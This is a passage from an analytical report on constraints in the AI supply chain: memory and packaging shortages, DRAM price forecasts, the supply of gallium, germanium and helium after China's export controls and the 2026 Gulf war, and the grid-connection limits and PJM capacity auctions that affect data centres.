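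TechSoda reports that the gap between CoWoS supply and demand should narrow from about 20% early in 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year. Chen's supply-chain sources also said in the third quarter that packaging was still short. TSMC can expand packaging capacity faster than N3 capacity, partly because interposer wiring is far coarser than the circuits on a logic die and does not need EUV machines.

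Chip designers also have alternatives to TSMC for packaging. Companies such as ASE and Amkor can do some of the work, and Nvidia used Amkor for H200s intended for China. Intel offers a rival method, EMIB, which embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate. Google and Amazon have adopted it to different degrees. Chiam and colleagues add that TSMC has no reason to build much more packaging capacity than its N3 wafers can fill.

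A rough calculation supports the view that memory had become scarcer than packaging. At 14 packages per wafer, 130,000 wafers a month could hold about 1.8 million large accelerators. Chiam and colleagues' figures for 2026 imply HBM demand equivalent to about 1.25 million accelerators a month with 288 GB each. The real gap could be much narrower, because this compares packaging at the end of the year with the year's average memory demand, and many accelerators are smaller.

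A lack of factory capacity explains the shortages of both HBM and ordinary DRAM. TechSoda argues that the new bottleneck is certification. A memory maker has to prove that its HBM works with a particular accelerator before selling it for that accelerator. Nvidia certified SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for Rubin in June 2026, but early estimates gave SK Hynix 60–70% of the orders and Samsung 20–30%. Certification can delay supply when a new generation arrives, and it strongly affects which company gets the business, but it does not explain the shortage of ordinary DRAM, which needs no approval from Nvidia.

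Nvidia's plans for Rubin Ultra, the successor to Rubin, are the clearest sign that memory limits accelerators. The original design used 12-layer stacks of HBM4e, an improved version of HBM4. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reports that since the third quarter Nvidia has also been evaluating 8-layer stacks and ordinary HBM4. With eight layers instead of twelve, the same supply of DRAM dies could equip at least 50% more accelerators, though each would have a third less memory. Nvidia would gain little from this if logic or packaging were much scarcer than memory. The DRAM shortage is not the only reason Nvidia is considering the change, as TrendForce also cites uncertainty about when memory makers will get HBM4e approved.

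### Memory prices in late 2026

DRAM prices were expected to keep rising in the fourth quarter of 2026, but more slowly. 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) cites press reports collected by TrendForce that contract prices rose by about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third, and would rise by about 20% in the fourth. Together these increases would roughly triple the price in nine months. Before this boom, the largest quarterly increases were around 35%, according to I-Connect007's *AI Architecture Evolution to Drive Memory Market to New Revenue Peak*.

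TrendForce's own forecasts were much lower. It expected ordinary DRAM prices to rise 13–18% in the third quarter and, according to 蘇 (2026) in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, 10–15% in the fourth. These forecasts compound to a rise of 24–36% over the two quarters, compared with 68% in the press reports. Different mixes of products and customers may account for part of the gap. 蘇 notes that some server-memory prices lagged behind the market because long-term contracts limited how far they could move.

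Memory remained hard to get even as price rises slowed. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reported in late October that manufacturers were restricting shipments, and that industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters. That figure more likely describes the supply left for buyers without long-term contracts than total output, because manufacturers were getting more bits out of their existing factories. Phone and PC makers are losing supply as memory manufacturers move capacity to server memory, and medical-device makers compete for some of the same parts.

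High prices also use up AI companies' budgets. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimated in August that DRAM and flash storage would take 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It expected total capital spending to grow by 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027. If total spending in 2025 is set at 100, these figures imply the following.

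| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and storage | 93 | 202 |
| Everything else | 105 | 95 |

Spending on buildings, power equipment, processors and everything else would fall by 9% during a construction boom. That seems unlikely, and TrendForce has since lowered its forecasts of memory revenue for 2027. Even a smaller shift would leave cloud companies with less money for the rest of each data centre.

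### How long the shortage could last

Memory makers entered the boom with little room to expand. A glut had left the industry with 31 weeks of inventory in early 2023, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Super-Cycle?*, and manufacturers were still cautious in late 2025. TrendForce's *Memory Industry to Maintain Cautious CapEx in 2026* (2025) forecast that investment in DRAM would rise by only 14% in 2026, to $61.3 billion, and add little output. *Why the memory market is still tight* (2026), by the research firm IDC, describes this restraint as deliberate, with manufacturers limiting output and letting prices reflect the scarcity. But by 2026 they lacked the cleanroom space to expand quickly even if they had wanted to.

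Memory makers have since started to build. TrendForce reported in July 2026 that several planned to open new capacity in 2027, but that construction and equipment installation would delay any meaningful increase until the second half of that year. SK Hynix's new plants are unlikely to ease the shortage before late 2027, according to *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Since a wafer takes months to process, most of the extra memory should reach buyers in 2028.

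Most forecasts fit this schedule. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* cites industry forecasts of shortages through at least 2027, and IDC expects them to last beyond 2027 for some types of memory. Hwang (2026) notes in *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27* that some analysts predict a shortage through 2030, but thinks 2028 is the likely turning point because new factories will be increasing output by then. Kye-hyun Kyung, a former head of Samsung's chip division, is more optimistic and thinks prices could start to fall in the second half of 2027, partly because of heavy Chinese investment (SemiMedia, *Memory chip prices set to ease in late 2027*, 2026).

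Prices can stop rising well before the shortage ends. In November TrendForce forecast the following quarterly increases for ordinary DRAM, according to EconoTimes.

| Quarter | Price increase |
|---|---|
| Q4 2026 | 10–15% |
| Q1 2027 | 5–10% |
| Q2 2027 | 3–8% |
| Q3 2027 | 0–5% |
| Q4 2027 | 0–5% |

On this path, DRAM would cost 8–31% more at the end of 2027 than a year earlier, even though prices had almost stopped rising. TrendForce's base case is for prices to fall in 2028, according to Yicai's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026). Buyers had become more cautious because changes in American policy could slow data-centre construction and Nvidia might change how it finances smaller cloud companies.

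Some Chinese cloud companies have reduced their orders for 2027. *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어* (권, 2026) reports that North American companies quickly took the DRAM they gave up, which is good evidence that demand still exceeded supply in late 2026. The flash storage market has weakened faster. In October TrendForce expected flash prices to rise by 15–20% in the fourth quarter. By late November it expected them to fall throughout 2027, because the Chinese cuts were larger than the extra North American orders.

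DRAM could follow flash. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, also from CSIS, warns that the investment boom could end in overcapacity. Counterpoint Research's *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 38* expects DRAM capacity to grow by 50% over 2026–28, with the expansion arriving more than six months earlier than previously expected. It also warns that server buyers may be placing duplicate orders, which would inflate apparent demand. The sudden change in the flash market counts against IDC's argument that AI has ended memory's cycle of booms and gluts. Long-term contracts are a better reason to expect a milder downturn, since they commit large customers to buy. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* reports that these contracts are becoming more common.

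The supply of ordinary DRAM depends mainly on how fast demand for HBM grows. Suppose HBM uses a quarter of DRAM wafers and total capacity grows by half over two years. If all the new capacity went to HBM, its output could triple while ordinary DRAM stayed level. That would meet growth in HBM demand of about 73% a year, or somewhat more if better manufacturing processes fit more bits on each wafer. If HBM demand doubled each year, ordinary DRAM output would have to shrink. If it grew by 50% a year, the remaining wafers could raise ordinary DRAM output by about 25%, which could produce a glut if phone and PC sales were still weak.

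## Minerals, gases and other chip materials

Chip factories also depend on minerals, gases and chemicals, some of which come almost entirely from one country. Supplies have been disrupted twice since 2023, when China restricted exports of gallium and germanium and when the 2026 war in the Gulf cut off much of the world's helium. Prices rose sharply both times, but neither disruption has visibly reduced the output of AI chips.

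### What the materials do

Logic and memory dies are made of silicon and need almost no gallium, but gallium matters more for the equipment around them. Gallium nitride switches waste less electricity than silicon switches when converting it to the low voltages that chips use. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the power density of AI servers to rise fourfold by 2027, which would make efficient conversion more valuable. Gallium arsenide is used in some of the lasers that send data between servers. Germanium in the core of optical fibres keeps the light from escaping.

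Helium conducts heat well and does not react with other materials. Etching machines blow it behind the wafer to carry heat away. Technicians also use it to find leaks in vacuum chambers, because its small atoms pass through tiny gaps. Surya Iyer, president of the chipmaker Polar, estimates that 40–50% of the machines in a fab use helium, according to 张.

Neon makes up most of the gas in the lasers of deep-ultraviolet lithography machines, which fabs still use for many layers of even the most advanced chips.

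The best public figures for these materials come from the US Geological Survey (USGS). The table uses figures from its *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026) and *Helium and Rare Gases* (Goodin, 2026).

| Material | World output, 2025 | Largest producer | US stocks | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | About 900 tonnes | China, 99% | 3.4 tonnes held by users, about nine weeks' use | Silicon or indium phosphide in some uses, none in many military ones |
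| Germanium | No reliable total | China | Not published | Silicon in some electronics, special glass in infrared lenses |
| Helium | 190 million m³ | United States, 43% | No government stockpile, some private storage | None for the coldest uses |
| Neon | 0.8 million m³ | Not published (US share 14%) | No government stockpile | Other inert gases in some uses, but not in these lasers |

Neon supply from Russia and Ukraine has been limited since their war began, but companies have opened new plants elsewhere, mostly in Asia. Neon comes from air, so any country with the right equipment can produce it.

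Other materials are scarce because few companies know how to make them well enough. Wafer makers melt silicon in crucibles of very pure quartz, much of it from around Spruce Pine in North Carolina. A hurricane stopped mining there in 2024, but the mines reopened within weeks. A handful of Japanese companies make most advanced photoresist, which is hard to stockpile because it spoils within months. The substrates under large accelerators need an insulating film that comes mainly from Ajinomoto. They also need a glass cloth that barely expands when heated, and Nittobo is its leading supplier. USGS does not track manufactured goods like these, so their supply is harder to assess than that of gallium. Replacing a supplier is slow because chipmakers have to test a new material in their own process before relying on it.

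### Why by-products respond weakly to price

Gallium has no mines of its own, so mining companies cannot respond to a higher price by digging more of it, as they can with copper. Refineries that turn bauxite into alumina, the raw material for aluminium, can extract the small amount of gallium dissolved in their processing liquid. A tonne of bauxite contains about 50 grams of gallium. Even if a refinery recovered all of it, the gallium would be worth $29 at the average American import price of $580 per kilogram, too little for a company to build an alumina refinery for gallium alone.

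Refineries can add equipment to recover gallium from the bauxite they already process. Mines produce more than 400 million tonnes of bauxite a year, which contain over 20,000 tonnes of gallium, but producers worldwide recover only about 900 tonnes of gallium. Higher prices can therefore raise output, but only after refineries install the equipment.

Most helium comes from natural gas. Plants that make liquefied natural gas (LNG) cool the gas until it turns to liquid, while the helium remains a gas that the operator can collect. Qatar shipped 82.4 million tonnes of LNG in 2025, according to S&P Global. At a round $500 per tonne, that was worth about $41 billion. Qatar's 63 million m³ of helium, at Goodin's base price of $12 per m³, was worth about $0.76 billion. If the price of helium tripled, the combined revenue would rise by less than 4%, which is too little to justify producing more LNG.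 But when LNG production stops, helium production stops too.

Some newer producers drill for helium itself, in deposits that contain little or no natural gas, and can respond to helium prices. Six new helium operations opened in the United States in 2025. But exploration and construction take years, so new projects are little help in a sudden shortage.

### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the market shares:

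HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal suppliers score 2,500. American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to the whole AI supply chain.

| Market | Shares counted by | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
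| Use of AI models | Company | 19% | about 1,150 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Company | about 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | Company | 90% | 8,100 |
| Gallium | Country | 99% | 9,804 |
| EUV lithography machines | Company | 100% | about 10,000 |

Akimitsu concludes that concentration is lowest in the markets that regulators watch most closely and rises towards the raw materials. The pattern is probably real but less steep than the figures show. The figure for AI models comes from OpenRouter, a service developers use to send requests to many models. It excludes people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly, so the true concentration index for AI models is probably higher.

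The index also mixes companies with countries. Several Chinese companies produce gallium, and counting them separately would lower gallium's score. Counting by country makes sense if the concern is an export ban, since one government can block exports from all of them.

A high HHI is also a poor predictor of where the next disruption will occur. Goodin's figures give helium an HHI of about 3,100 by country, less than a third of gallium's, yet helium suffered the larger loss of supply. The world figure doesn't show how much some buyers relied on one seller. Taiwan bought nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). That share alone gives those imports an HHI of at least 7,700.

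### Is the danger price or availability?

Akimitsu argues that the danger with such materials is losing them, not paying more for them. The reasoning starts from an input's share of a product's cost:

cost share = price of the input × amount used per product ÷ cost of the product

When the price of an input rises by a small percentage, the product's cost rises by that percentage times the input's share of the cost. If gallium makes up 0.01% of a server's cost, a 10% rise in the price of gallium raises the server's cost by 0.001%.

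Actual spending supports the first half of the argument. The United States imported about $15 million of gallium metal and $120 million of gallium arsenide wafers in 2025, according to Schnebele. Five large technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital investment that year, according to the IEA. Even if every gram of those imports had gone into their data centres, the cost share would have been

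$135 million ÷ $400 billion = 0.03%

A tenfold price increase would then have raised their spending by about 0.3%. The true effect would be much smaller, because most of the gallium went elsewhere.

The second half, that losing the input stops production, depends on two further conditions. One is that nothing can replace the input. A server maker without gallium nitride can use silicon or silicon carbide switches, which would make power supplies somewhat less efficient or larger, so losing gallium would not stop the production of accelerators. Helium is a better example of an input that chipmakers cannot do without.

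The other condition is that chipmakers cannot outbid other users for the remaining supply, but they easily can, because helium is a tiny share of their costs. Chipmaking accounts for an estimated 10–15% of world helium demand (Krugel, 2026, *Helium demand balloons as Mideast supplies deflate*). At the middle of that range, chipmakers use about 24 million m³ a year, worth roughly $290 million at the 2025 base price. The chip industry's annual sales exceed $600 billion, so tripling the price of helium would cost it about 0.1% of sales. Balloon sellers and welders would stop buying helium long before the price rose that far. Even if the world lost a quarter of its helium supply, the remainder would be at least five times what chipmakers use.

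Akimitsu's argument is therefore strongest when a government blocks sales or when supplies cannot reach a factory in time. In a partial shortage on an open market, prices rise and other users absorb most of the shortfall.

### China's controls on gallium and germanium

China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023, after the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China. In December 2024 it banned exports of both materials to the United States. In November 2025 it suspended the ban for one year as part of a wider trade truce.

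The ban did not leave the United States short of gallium. Schnebele estimates that US imports rose from 11 tonnes in 2024 to 25 tonnes in 2025, although the ban was in force for most of 2025. The average import price rose from $439 to $580 per kilogram. Consumption stayed at about 19 tonnes, so buyers may have been stockpiling. But imports of gallium arsenide wafers fell by about a quarter.

American buyers of gallium found new sellers, but mostly not new mines or refineries. *Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals* (Kumar, 2026) calls American resilience remarkable and credits a switch to Japanese, German and Canadian suppliers. But Japan and Russia, the only primary producers outside China, made about 9 tonnes between them, and Germany stopped primary production in 2016. Most of the 25 tonnes must therefore have been Chinese metal that passed through other countries, recycled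 scrap or old stock. American buyers would have had much more trouble if China had stopped other countries from reselling its gallium.

Germanium was harder to replace. China's licensing system reduced sales to every country, as its exports of germanium metal show.

| January to September | China's exports of germanium metal |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 36.7 tonnes |
| 2024 | 18.8 tonnes |
| 2025 | 7.5 tonnes |

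American imports of germanium metal fell by two-thirds in 2025, to 7 tonnes. Imports of germanium dioxide rose from 11 to 17 tonnes, which made up for less than half of the loss. Tolcin suggests buyers were stocking up before possible tariffs on Canadian goods. Fibre makers could still get germanium, but the price of the metal in Europe rose nearly fourfold, from an average of $1,392 per kilogram in 2023 to $5,380 in October 2025.

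The one-year suspension was due to end in November 2026, and it is unconfirmed whether China extended it. Exporters still needed licences during the suspension, so it did not restore free trade. A suspension that China can end gives buyers little reason to stop looking for other sources.

Building those sources should be possible. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times current gallium production. Western countries refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. Companies have announced projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea, and the US government has awarded $29.9 million for a demonstration plant in Louisiana.

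The main obstacle to producing gallium outside China is the risk of a price war. China can produce about 1,600 tonnes a year but made only 900 in 2025. The idle 700 tonnes of capacity are about 37 times American consumption, so Chinese producers could cut prices as soon as a foreign plant opened. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped production when cheaper Chinese gallium became available. Akimitsu recommends guaranteed purchases or a minimum price, which would protect a new plant if prices fell. The world's entire annual output costs only about half a billion dollars at American import prices, so these guarantees would be cheap compared with almost anything else in the AI supply chain.

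### The loss of Gulf helium in 2026

Qatar produced about a third of the world's helium before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in late February 2026. QatarEnergy stopped producing LNG and associated products on 2 March, after Iranian drones attacked a facility at Ras Laffan, Qatar's main gas complex. Missiles hit the complex on 18 and 19 March and damaged two LNG trains, the production lines that turn gas into liquid.

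LNG Industry's *QatarEnergy provides production update* puts the helium lost to lasting damage at 309.54 million cubic feet a year, or 14% of Qatar's helium exports. That is about 8.6 million m³, or 4.5% of world production. QatarEnergy expected repairs to take three to five years.

The temporary loss was much larger, because the undamaged trains had stopped too. Iran had also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf. Companies ship helium as a liquid in insulated containers, where it slowly warms and boils off, so they cannot hold a container for months until the route is safe.

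QatarEnergy was ready to restart in mid-June and could bring its undamaged LNG trains to full output within a month, according to a source quoted in Reuters' *QatarEnergy Ready to Restart LNG Output, Reach Current Capacity in One Month* (2026). CNN's *Qatar to resume normal LNG production "within a few weeks"* (2026) reported that Qatar's prime minister also expected normal production within weeks. Both forecasts were too optimistic. Krugel described output as still sharply reduced in August, with few ships able to leave the Gulf. By October, helium production had partly resumed and some ships were passing through the strait, but 张 reports that volumes were far below their pre-war level.

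No official total exists for the helium lost in 2026, but the dates and Qatar's normal output of about 5.25 million m³ a month give a rough range.

| Assumption | Helium lost in 2026 | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| No production from March to mid-July, then everything except the damaged trains | about 28 million m³ | 15% |
| No production from March to December | about 53 million m³ | 28% |

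The true figure is probably between the two, because production recovered only partly in the second half of the year. An early estimate by the consultant Anish Kapadia, in Industrial Info Resources' *QatarEnergy Declares Force Majeure on Long-Term LNG Contracts*, put the loss at about 11% of world supply, which now looks too low.

Other governments made the helium shortage worse by restricting exports to protect their own users. Russia introduced temporary export controls in April, and China followed with a temporary ban on 10 July (Hsiao, 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*). China produces only about 3 million m³ a year, so its ban removed little from the world market, but the ban suggests that Beijing did not expect a quick recovery.

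By July the United States had become the main source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). American helium exports had risen by 70% since the start of the war, according to 张. The United States exported 38 million m³ in 2025, so a 70% increase would add about 27 million m³ a year, replacing nearly all of the loss in the lower estimate.

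The United States probably cannot sustain the higher rate of helium exports for long. It produced about 81 million m³ in 2025 and used 51 million. If production and imports stayed level, exports at the higher rate would leave only about 24 million m³ for American users. Some of the extra helium must therefore have come from storage, and suppliers were drawing on underground caverns. The federal government could not help because it had finished selling its helium system in 2024 (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*). In October 2026 the Energy Department designated helium a critical material, which makes more federal financing available to producers.

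Helium spot prices tripled, according to both 张 and CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues, with spot prices tripling*. By October, it traded at $600–1,200 per thousand cubic feet, compared with a base price of $330 in 2025. Chipmakers could afford this. TSMC saw no bottlenecks several months into the shortage, and its later warnings were about equipment. This evidence is indirect, and companies do not like to reveal how much gas they have left. Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers usually keep little helium in reserve, so they would have been in serious trouble if American suppliers had not stepped in.

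### Hospital scanners and brain imaging

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) machines use superconducting magnets, which carry current without resistance only when they are extremely cold. Liquid helium keeps them at about −269 °C, and no other coolant works below −256 °C. MRI accounts for 15% of the helium used in the United States, nearly as much as semiconductors, fibre optics and controlled atmospheres combined.

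An older MRI scanner holds roughly 1,700 litres of liquid helium, or about 1,250 m³ of gas. That much gas cost about $15,000 at the 2025 base price and $27,000–54,000 at October 2026 prices, before liquefaction and delivery. A new scanner usually costs more than $1 million, so hospitals can generally absorb the increase. Most modern scanners also condense and reuse the helium that boils off, and some of the newest have sealed magnets that need only a few litres.

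The helium shortage is more likely to affect factories that fill new magnets, old MRI scanners that need regular refills, and hospitals whose magnet suddenly warms up and vents its helium. CBS News' *It's not just oil* warned of problems for makers of medical equipment. There is no good evidence so far that hospitals have cancelled scans on a large scale.

Brain-research laboratories are more exposed. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the weak magnetic fields that active neurons produce, and conventional MEG machines use superconducting sensors cooled in liquid helium. A machine without a recycling system can lose about 10 litres of liquid a day, equivalent to 2,700 m³ of gas a year. That gas would have cost about $32,000 at the 2025 base price and $58,000–117,000 at October's prices. Many research grants cannot cover such an increase, so a laboratory may have to scan less often, buy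 a recycling system or switch to newer sensors that don't need helium.

### When helium supply could recover

Helium supply should improve in stages. Qatar's remaining trains can return to full output once ships can leave the Gulf safely. A new LNG train is due to start in the first half of 2027 (Varghese, 2026, *First North Field East LNG train due in first half of '27*), but it will add helium only if Qatar extracts it from the train's gas. The two damaged trains should restart by mid-2029, near the early end of the original estimate, according to a December report (Cabral, 2026, *QatarEnergy's damaged facilities to be back online ahead of schedule*).

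Oman has proposed a plant that would produce 1,000 tonnes of helium a year, according to MEED's *Oman LNG announces helium project* (2026). That is about 5.9 million m³, or two-thirds of what the damaged Qatari trains used to provide. The plant would be at Sur, on the coast outside the Strait of Hormuz, so its helium could reach Asia even if the strait closed again.

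## Getting electricity from the grid

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, according to the IEA. Consumption at AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. The total is less than 2% of the world's electricity, but a single large site can need as much power as a city, and the local grid has to be able to deliver it. A developer can build a large data centre in under two years, but the transformers, lines and power plants that supply it often take four years or more. A site that depends on the grid may therefore be finished before it can get power.

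### Energy, power and water

Energy is an amount of electricity, and power is the rate at which a site uses it. A 500 MW site running at full power all year would use

500 MW × 8,760 hours = about 4.4 TWh

The world's data centres use 485 TWh a year, an average of 55 GW. Grid planners care most about power, because they need enough plants and lines for the hours when demand is highest. Data centres draw heavily at all hours, including those. More than 90% of their load is continuous, according to PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026). PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. Its territory includes northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres.

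Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses ends up as heat. Evaporating water removes this heat efficiently, but each litre absorbs only about 2.4 megajoules. A 500 MW site that relied on evaporation alone would need about 208 litres a second, or 18 million litres a day. In dry places, operators can use closed cooling systems that consume very little water. These need more electricity, especially in hot weather, when the grid may already be under strain. A site with little water may therefore need a larger grid connection. A cool climate reduces the water and electricity needed for cooling.

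### Connecting a 500 MW site

The developer first applies to the local utility, usually with a deposit and proof of control over the land. The utility's engineers then simulate the grid with the new site connected, removing one line or power plant at a time to check that nothing else overloads. AI sites complicate the study because their servers' demand can repeatedly swing by more than half of rated capacity within a second, according to the IEA. On a 500 MW site, that could mean a swing of 250 MW.

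The site also needs a substation, where transformers lower the voltage from the transmission lines and circuit breakers disconnect equipment when something fails. Three 300 MW transformers would let the site keep running if one broke. If the nearby transmission lines are full, the utility has to upgrade them or build new ones. If the region has no spare generation, someone has to build a power plant too.

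| Step | Approximate time in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Application and study | 6 months to 2 years |
| Substation construction | 1–2 years |
| Large transformers | 3–4 years, up from about 18 months |
| New high-voltage lines | 4–8 years, sometimes longer |
| Gas turbines | 3–4 years, up from about 18 months |
| Complete gas power plant | About 4 years, or up to 6 for the most efficient type |

The times for transformers, turbines and power plants come from PJM and from *US Grid Constraints*, another SemiAnalysis report, by Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026). The other times are rough industry norms and vary widely between utilities. PJM's figure for transformers covers those that raise the voltage at power plants. Substations use similar machines, and *US Grid Constraints* reports that shortages of transformers and breakers are delaying data centres as well.

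The steps after the study can overlap, so the slowest one decides the date:

time to power = study + the longest of (substation and transformers, new lines, new generation)

Suppose the study takes a year and the utility orders equipment only after finishing it. If the existing lines and power plants have spare capacity, the wait for transformers determines the date, and the site gets power four to five years after the application. If the site needs a new line, the wait is five to nine years. A developer can save time by reserving transformers before the study is finished, but may then own them for a site the utility cannot serve.

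Utilities often deliver power later than they promised. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe a typical case in which a utility promises 500 MW for 2027 and later moves the date to 2029 because transformers, breakers or network upgrades will not be ready. That is enough power for about 330,000 accelerators at 1.5 kW per chip, the amount xAI's Colossus needed. The developer bears most of the risk. It may have to post large guarantees or promise to pay for electricity whether or not the site uses it, while the utility often pays no penalty for being late.

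New power plants are slow to build partly because demand for gas turbines has surged. Orders rose 70% in 2025, according to the IEA. PJM estimates that developing a gas plant now takes 44 months, up from 24. Combined-cycle plants, which use the turbine's exhaust heat to make more electricity, are the most efficient gas plants but take the longest to build. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the United States to add less than 10 GW of gas plants a year in 2026 and 2027, because too few are far enough along in construction.

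Power plants need permission to connect to the grid, but many projects that get it are never built. About 57 GW of projects have completed studies by the grid operator PJM and signed or been offered connection agreements. Yet since 2020, developers have cancelled about 24 GW of projects with signed agreements, including 13.5 GW of gas. Local permits caused 29% of the changes to construction schedules that PJM has recorded since 2023.

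PJM argues from this that its approval process is no longer the bottleneck. That is probably true for new applications, which it expects to process in one to two years. But by PJM's account, a plant due to open by June 2027 would probably have applied between 2015 and 2021, under the old, much slower process. PJM's past delays therefore contributed to the present shortage.

### Accredited capacity

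A gigawatt of solar panels produces nothing at night, and a gas plant can break down in a cold snap. Planners therefore count only part of each source's rated output, called its accredited capacity. PJM simulates the grid under many combinations of weather and breakdowns and adds up the electricity that customers would go without. It then compares a small addition of a given source with the same amount of an imaginary plant that never fails:

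accreditation = shortage prevented by the source ÷ shortage prevented by the perfect plant

If 100 MW of perfect capacity would prevent 1,000 MWh of shortages and 100 MW of solar would prevent 70 MWh, PJM accredits solar at 7%.

Each new solar farm tends to contribute less to meeting peak demand than the last because solar farms all produce during the same hours. Suppose a region's demand is 100 GW at 3 pm and 92 GW at 7 pm, and that solar farms produce 70% of their rated output at 3 pm and 10% at 7 pm. The table shows how much demand is left for other power plants as the region adds solar.

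| Solar installed | Left at 3 pm | Left at 7 pm | Higher of the two | Reduction from the last 10 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 GW | 92 GW | 100 GW | |
| 10 GW | 93 GW | 91 GW | 93 GW | 7 GW |
| 20 GW | 86 GW | 90 GW | 90 GW | 3 GW |
| 30 GW | 79 GW | 89 GW | 89 GW | 1 GW |

The third batch of panels generates as much electricity as the first, but most of it comes when the region no longer needs help.

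Each battery added to a grid is worth less than the one before because batteries run out. A 100 MW four-hour battery stores 400 MWh, so it can supply 100 MW throughout a four-hour shortage but only 40 MW on average over ten hours. The first batteries on a grid cover the short shortages, leaving the longer ones. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues conclude that another four-hour battery now adds little on most American grids.

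PJM's near-term figures for batteries are less bleak. The table combines PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2025/2026 Base Residual Auction* with its newer *Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings For Period Delivery Year 2028/29*. The ratings from 2030/31 onwards are only indicative. The last column shows how much of each source it would take to supply a 500 MW site in 2028/29. PJM requires 0.94 MW of accredited capacity for each megawatt of peak demand that year, so the site would need 470 MW.

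| Source | 2025/26 | 2028/29 | 2030/31 | 2042/43 | Needed for 500 MW in 2028/29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 95% | 96% | 96% | 92% | 490 MW |
| Gas, combined cycle | 79% | 78% | 73% | 75% | 600 MW |
| Four-hour battery | 59% | 59% | 42% | 19% | 800 MW |
| Onshore wind | 35% | 34% | 40% | 18% | 1,380 MW |
| Solar with tracking | 14% | 10% | 8% | 7% | 4,700 MW |

PJM's *Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings for Period 2028/2029 through 2042/2043* (2026) attributes the fall in battery ratings mainly to winter. In a long cold spell, power plant outages last many hours and demand remains high overnight, so batteries run down and cannot recharge. The ratings also depend on the number of batteries, because PJM expects solar and batteries to replace retiring plants that can run for days, which makes winter shortages more likely. Winter also keeps solar's rating low, and that rating has little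 further to fall because solar already contributes almost nothing on a dark January morning.

### PJM's shortfall

PJM holds auctions in which power plants promise to be available in a future year in return for a fixed payment. The auctions show whether a region has room for more data centres, which planners call headroom:

headroom = accredited supply − peak demand − required reserve

All three terms must be in the same unit. For the year starting in June 2027, PJM forecast a peak of 164,579 MW and wanted rated capacity 20% above that, according to Langbein (2025), in *27/28 BRA Results*. The average accreditation of its power sources was 77.2%, so demand and reserve together came to

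164,579 × 1.20 × 0.772 = about 152,400 MW of accredited capacity

This is lower than the peak because accreditation mostly reflects performance in winter emergencies, and many plants can deliver more on a summer afternoon. Subtracting the unadjusted peak from accredited supply would greatly exaggerate the shortage.

The auction secured 134,478 MW, and utilities that arrange their own capacity supplied another 11,299 MW:

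headroom = 134,478 + 11,299 − 152,400 = −6,623 MW

PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025) gave the same figure. PJM later put the shortfall at 6,517 MW, after allowing for customers who had promised to use less electricity when prices are high. PJM created the auction in 2007, and this was the first time it had missed its requirement.

The next auction, in July 2026, fell 6,831 MW short. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives the results of both auctions and earlier ones.

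| Year starting in June | Price per MW per day | Total payments | Reserve secured | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | 20.4% | 17.7% |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 18.9% | 18.6% |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 14.7% | 20.0% |

PJM sets its reserve target so that supply should fall short on no more than one day in ten years. A reserve below that target raises the risk, but it does not mean that PJM expects blackouts.

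Supply appeared to grow by about 3,700 MW between the last two auctions, but only 525 MW came from new plants and upgrades. Most of the rest came from higher accreditation and from existing plants that had not taken part before. Forecast peak demand rose by only about 1,400 MW, but the capacity requirement rose by about as much as supply because PJM also raised the accredited capacity it requires for each megawatt of demand. The physical balance therefore changed much less than either total suggests.

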